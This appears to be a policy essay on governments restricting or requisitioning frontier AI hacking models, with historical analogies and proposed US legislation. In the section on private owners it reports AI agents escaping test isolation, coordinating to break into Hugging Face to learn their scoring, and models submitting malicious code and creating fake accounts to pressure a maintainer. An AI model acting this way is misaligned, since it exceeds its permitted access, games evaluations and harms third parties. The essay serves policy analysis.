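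A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take years of further investment. Spies may also want know-how. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former engineer at Google, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. A government that requisitions a model creates another copy for spies to target, though it may guard that copy better than the developer guards the original.

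#### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap between restricted and open models as preparation time for defenders. In a hypothetical case, restricting a model prevents $50 million of damage a month by keeping it from attackers, but costs defenders $20 million a month because they can't use it either. The restriction stops preventing damage once attackers can download an equally capable open model.

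| Length of restriction | Net benefit if the gap is 4 months | Net benefit if the gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $120 million | $120 million |
| 7 months | $60 million | $210 million |
| 12 months | –$40 million | $110 million |

A restriction that outlasts the gap continues to hinder defenders without preventing any attacks. The table somewhat overstates this harm, because defenders could download the open model too. It also omits the value of repairs, which lasts after the gap closes. A restriction is therefore most useful if maintainers can use the model while attackers cannot, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. The June export order cut off both groups, and defenders lost 18 days of a window that may last only four months.

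A state that uses the model for attack can keep some of its gains for longer, because an intruder may stay in a network after the software flaw that let it in is fixed. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

Computing power may also matter more than who holds the best weights. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. If two states have equally good models, the one with more chips can search more software at once. That advantage lasts longer than a few months' lead, but requisitioning a model does not provide it.

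### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state takes a step to protect itself, other states see a threat and arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and other states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

A requisitioned cyber model almost completely meets Jervis's second condition, that other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Suppose the United States takes a model to find flaws in its own power grid. China uses some of the same software, so the flaws that American engineers fix at home would still give access to Chinese systems until someone fixed them there too. Chinese officials could not see whether the Americans were reporting the flaws or keeping them for an attack. They would have reason to prepare for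 an attack, and American officials would then see those preparations as a threat. Jervis's other condition, that offense has the advantage over defense, is less certain because frontier models help with both attack and repair.

The dilemma leads to an arms race only if the rival learns of the requisition and would not have armed anyway. The evidence on whether China would have armed anyway is weak. Beijing published its draft mobilisation law in April 2026, two months before the US export order, so the order cannot have prompted it. The draft export list came four months after the order, but the timing does not show that the order led to the list.

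There is better evidence that states try to escape dependence on a foreign supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington approved limited sales, even though the H200 outperformed the domestic chips available. Beijing accepted a short-term loss to build up its own chip industry. Allies have the same motive, because a state can want to avoid dependence without fearing an attack.

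### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

The United States cut its ally Britain off from atomic technology in 1946, although British research had at first been ahead. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a small amount of uranium-235 could make a bomb. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that the idea was practical. Britain shared the committee's report with the Americans, whose far larger project soon overtook the British one.

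Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill combined the American and British atomic bomb projects, and British scientists went to work on the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. They kept both agreements secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when debating the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act. During the debate, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada led to the arrest of a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. The Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August, barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

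In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. A few months earlier Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, had told colleagues that he did not want an American Secretary of State to talk to any of his successors the way one had just talked to him. Britain and the United States agreed on a limited exchange of information in 1948, and Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb. Talks about fuller cooperation broke down in 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain tested its own bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

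Congress loosened the rules slightly in 1954. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb the next month, President Eisenhower pressed Congress to go further. In July 1958 Congress amended the law, and the United States and Britain signed a defence agreement that let them share weapon designs. The amendment limited such help to allies that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, because it had built its own weapons after the Act cut off its access to American nuclear information.

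Britain's nuclear ambition predated the McMahon Act. Ministers had approved a research centre and a reactor to make plutonium in 1945. But the Act ended cooperation with the United States, which was the main alternative to an independent bomb. It also failed to preserve the American monopoly, since the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did.

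Britain's scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the bomb they tested in 1952 was useful for years. An ally that wanted its own frontier model today would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier, because if it took six years to match Mythos 5, its model would be far out of date.

### How allies responded in June 2026

The export order of 12 June treated allies like everyone else. A single unnamed source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said only that the government was in touch with Washington. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Brussels also had to take its case to the White House.

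#### Statements

Politicians reacted within days. Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. Former French Prime Minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as different as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders demanded AI sovereignty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain.

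The European Commission was milder, saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

#### Spending and procurement

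Changes in spending are much harder to trace to the order. The Commission's plan for €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud computing and AI came out on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown. Nolan notes that the Commission had not decided how to finance it, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard.

Britain also pointed to existing programmes. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister cites £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. A peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed that it train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That might buy a useful model, but almost certainly not a replacement for Mythos 5. The minister promised to look into the proposal, but said that sovereignty meant supplying technologies that other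 countries could not do without. On that view, Britain would gain leverage over the Americans without matching their models. In July, Carnegie Endowment (2026) still treated Britain's strategy as a choice for its new government.

Companies also announced new projects, though their motives are uncertain. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others planned to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. They announced it at about the time of the shutdown, so they had probably begun planning earlier. On 21 July Microsoft and Mistral agreed to a multibillion-dollar expansion of computing capacity in Europe, according to the technology site Noqta. Futurum's *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* connects the deal with the June suspension, but that is an analyst's interpretation. European customers who get Mistral's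 models through Microsoft still depend on an American company.

In August Mistral launched a scheme to pool companies' long-term commitments to buy European computing power. It later agreed to develop models with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, starting with cybersecurity and voice. If that work succeeds, another state will have a supplier of cyber models outside American control, whether or not the shutdown influenced the deal.

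Open models give other countries a cheaper option. Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call both releases responses to American policy, but as with GLM-5.2, the order could have affected little beyond their timing and marketing.

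### Who got access afterwards

When Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, it restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for a while after Fable 5 returned worldwide.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* shows that in June it had only an offer and was still negotiating secure arrangements, though some reports counted it among the users cut off that month. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. An unnamed insider told the site that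 Britain's AISI, which had tested Mythos 5 before its release, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so even a favoured partner may have fallen a version behind.

OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The export order therefore cannot explain all of the delay with Mythos, and the terms of access must have mattered too. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* suggests that European pressure may have helped, since the Commission's powers to demand access for evaluation took effect on 2 August. The Commission has not said whether that pressure helped.

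### The US–China talks

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. After the September meeting, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said that AI should always stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement. This is a weaker commitment than the one from November 2024, when both governments stated in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear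 weapons.

None of these commitments would stop either state from taking a model to use in attacks, and neither could easily check the other's promise not to. A model is harder for inspectors to find than a missile silo, because a copy fits on a few drives and can run in an ordinary data centre. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that AI chips keep occasional records of the weights they are training, so that inspectors can check for forbidden training runs. Such a system might reveal that a state was building a large new model, but it would be far less useful for finding a copy of an existing model running on a few dozen undeclared chips.

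A ban on requisition would also fail to address most of what worries rival states, because governments can use these models without requisitioning them. The NSA reportedly began using Mythos Preview that way, and Chinese intelligence agencies can ask a company for help. The harm to the owner of a hacked network is the same whether the attacker seized the model, bought access or downloaded it.

Limits on what states do with models would be somewhat easier to check, because victims can look for intrusions. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye counted far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A promise not to attack hospitals or power grids could work similarly, but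 investigators would often struggle to prove who was responsible.

The incident channel may be the most useful result of the talks. In September Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. If a model in such a test broke into a Chinese ministry's network, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before China retaliated, though Chinese officials might not believe them.

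## Whether the state should hold this power

Controlling a model gives a state a lead of only a few months, so the case for letting governments take models or stop their release depends largely on who should control them. Supporters of state control argue that some models work as weapons, and that private owners should not be the only ones deciding who holds weapons. Because only the state answers to the public for such decisions, they conclude, it must be able to take a model or stop its release.

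### The case for state control

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order a company to shut down a model. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says the government must be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, calls this authority a national security necessity (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

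They all ask for a power to stop models, but not to requisition them. The press release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weak evidence that voters want state control, because they can want companies to be able to shut models down without wanting a cabinet secretary to do it.

#### Are the models weapons?

A model that can take over AISI's hardest simulated network has at least some of the uses of a weapon, but it can also help repair software. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser. The Cato Institute cites Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who thinks the kind of information Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers.

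In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal in June, Dario Amodei compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He thinks later ones may come to resemble nuclear material and need harsher rules. The aircraft comparison seems to justify a power to restrict models but not to requisition them, since an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft but does not take it away to fly it. The analogy is weaker for deliberate misuse, because aviation rules mostly prevent accidents, whereas governments worry at least as much about people using a hacking model to do harm on purpose.

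#### Can private owners be left to decide?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking ability. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused the incident. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* adds that no human had directed the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

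Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation. It concluded that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

AISI, a government tester, had a similar failure. It reported in October that during one of its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

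These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their strongest models, and that their mistakes affect people who had no say in the tests. They are weaker evidence for requisition, because AISI's experience suggests that an agency holding the weights could make the same mistakes, and because the argument is about who gets access rather than containment. Project Glasswing is better evidence on access, since Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos Preview first, and everyone it left out had nobody to appeal to.

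#### Is the state more answerable?

Companies answer to courts and customers. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, the Los Angeles Times reported. A government answers to voters, legislators and judges, but secrecy around hacking weakens all three checks. Voters, for instance, cannot judge an operation they have never heard of.

The US government was not very accountable for its export order in June. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that six days after the order, the government had given no official explanation. Krikorian says the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. The Commerce Department then withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it. The state can be more accountable than a company, but only if the law requires officials to give reasons and lets someone challenge them.

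Someone who accepts the whole argument might still prefer a milder remedy. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want the government to help companies protect their weights, negotiate access to models that developers use only in-house, and keep a reserve of cleared experts for emergencies. They would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Officials could do all this without the power to seize or block a model. But if a company refused to cooperate in an emergency, they could only try to persuade it.

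### The case against

Requisition would give the best hacking tools to the executive, which already runs the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and federal prosecutions. Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models, also warns that AI could let a government bypass democratic oversight.

Political favouritism is a more immediate worry. Rozenshtein notes that in June the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for banning the company, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". This does not prove that the order was retaliation, since Commerce issued it and both men work at the Pentagon.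 But a company on bad terms with officials has reason to doubt that they will judge its models fairly.

A formal review process could also be abused. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout fears that future officials could use the voluntary review to pressure developers over lawful content, and that only rich companies could get through it easily. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of proposing strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Rasser replies that the present system is more open to capture than a review agency would be, because the June order began with a private report from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary.

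Defenders also lose a tool when the state stops a model. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, says Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. He concludes that the scarce resource is people who can sort and fix flaws. That qualifies his own case for wide access, since finding more flaws does not make anyone safer unless they are fixed.

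### Disclosing or keeping a zero-day

A government that finds zero-days with a seized model has to decide whether to disclose each one or keep it secret. The United States does this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. A board of intelligence, military and civilian officials then weighs how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or military operations. The rules favour disclosure, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. GCHQ published a similar process for Britain in 2018.

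Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if others learn to exploit it. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

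A seized model would first strain this process by finding more flaws than it could handle. The US government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the board could consider 20 flaws a month, it would need more than six years to get through a batch the size of Anthropic's. Officials would have to let software sort most of the flaws, or send them straight to the makers of the affected products without a vote. The June executive order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to help find and patch flaws, and the clearinghouse could do some of the sorting.

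An agency could also avoid the process almost entirely, because the rules apply to flaws the government has already found. An agency with its own copy of a strong model would not need to stockpile flaws. It could wait until it had a target and then search that target's software. The board would hear of the flaw just as the agency was about to use it, when the pressure to keep it secret would be greatest.

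The argument for disclosing flaws gets stronger, however, when models do the searching. If one model can find a flaw, others, including open ones, will probably soon be able to find it too. A flaw that might once have stayed secret for years could now be of little use by the next annual review.

### Designs for a lawful power

Rozenshtein thinks that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process, but he leaves the details open. Amodei would require outside testers to examine the largest models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would let the government block or reverse a release based on the results, with protection against political favouritism.

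Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes an independent agency that could respond in stages, from requiring a fix to restricting access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that Commerce enforce restrictions only after CAISI issues a written finding. It would also require the executive to notify Congress within 48 hours.

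Two House bills from July contain emergency powers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The other is Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Amodei | Rasser | Atlantic Council | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
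|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping a model | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Acute, credible threat | Broad, ongoing harm | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Evidence | Outside assessment | Independent validation | Written finding | Preliminary view, then a written finding | The Secretary's determination |
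| Who decides | The government | A new agency | Commerce, on CAISI's finding | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Time limit | Not specified | 30 days to issue a written determination | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Appeal | Unspecified safeguards | The courts | A published appeal process | A hearing, then a federal trial court | A petition within 48 hours, or the D.C. Circuit |

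Neither bill would compensate a company for an order that proved mistaken, and neither Rasser nor the Atlantic Council proposes compensation. These designs also don't limit how the government itself uses models for hacking, and the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Amodei wants courts and legislators to oversee autonomous weapons, but that would not cover an agency using a model to break into networks.

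The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure, but it would not have given Anthropic prompt judicial review in June. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Commerce Secretary replaced it with a final one, which could take up to 45 days. The June order lasted 18 days. The company could get a hearing sooner, but the Secretary or an officer he chose would conduct it.

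The bill would also make its procedure the only way for the executive to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some uses of export law, but Commerce could cite other grounds, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which it cited in June.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the incidents that its sponsors cite. It applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would be harder to bring under the Act, because nobody had lost control of the model.

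A Senate bill, S. 2938, would go further than any emergency power. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations unless they complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) suggests another route. A voluntary cybersecurity framework from 2014 became binding on federal agencies three years later, without a new statute, because the White House controlled their budgets. The government could use its AI contracts in a similar way, though companies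 would have none of the rights of appeal that a statute could give them.

### One emergency under each design

Suppose a company tells officials that users can bypass the safeguards on its public model and get help breaking into the control software of American water-treatment plants. Nobody has attacked a plant. A Chinese open-weight model succeeds at the same attack in one of ten attempts. The company needs ten days to fix its filter, and the software's maker is using the model to look for related flaws.

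Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop public access that evening if he thought a catastrophe was imminent. He could exempt the software's maker, because the bill allows orders that cover only some users. The company might object that the public can already get this help from the open model, but no judge could hear that objection for weeks.

Rasser's agency would have until Thursday to check the claim and could then restrict access until the company fixed the filter. An independent check seems worth three days' exposure unless officials know that an attack is close.

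The Atlantic Council's test would not allow a suspension, because no harm is under way. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not act until there was an incident, such as an attack that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. Both thresholds would have protected Fable 5 in June, but they seem too high in this case.

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado 2026) would normally give the company time to fix its safeguards, but would allow faster action against a credible risk of catastrophe. It would also require officials to show that the capability was not already available in open or foreign models. Officials and the company could argue for a long time about whether a capability counts as available when one of those models succeeds once in ten attempts. Amodei's plan could lead to a block once outside testers had confirmed the danger, while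 Rosen and Covino's experts could only advise.

If the Pentagon then wanted its own copy of the model to attack a foreign country's water plants, none of these designs would determine whether it could have one. It would have to rely on older laws that fit model weights badly. Congress could write a new law, but would have to decide who pays the company and what happens to the flaws the model finds. If American plants used the same software as the foreign ones, every flaw the Pentagon kept secret for its attack would leave them exposed too.
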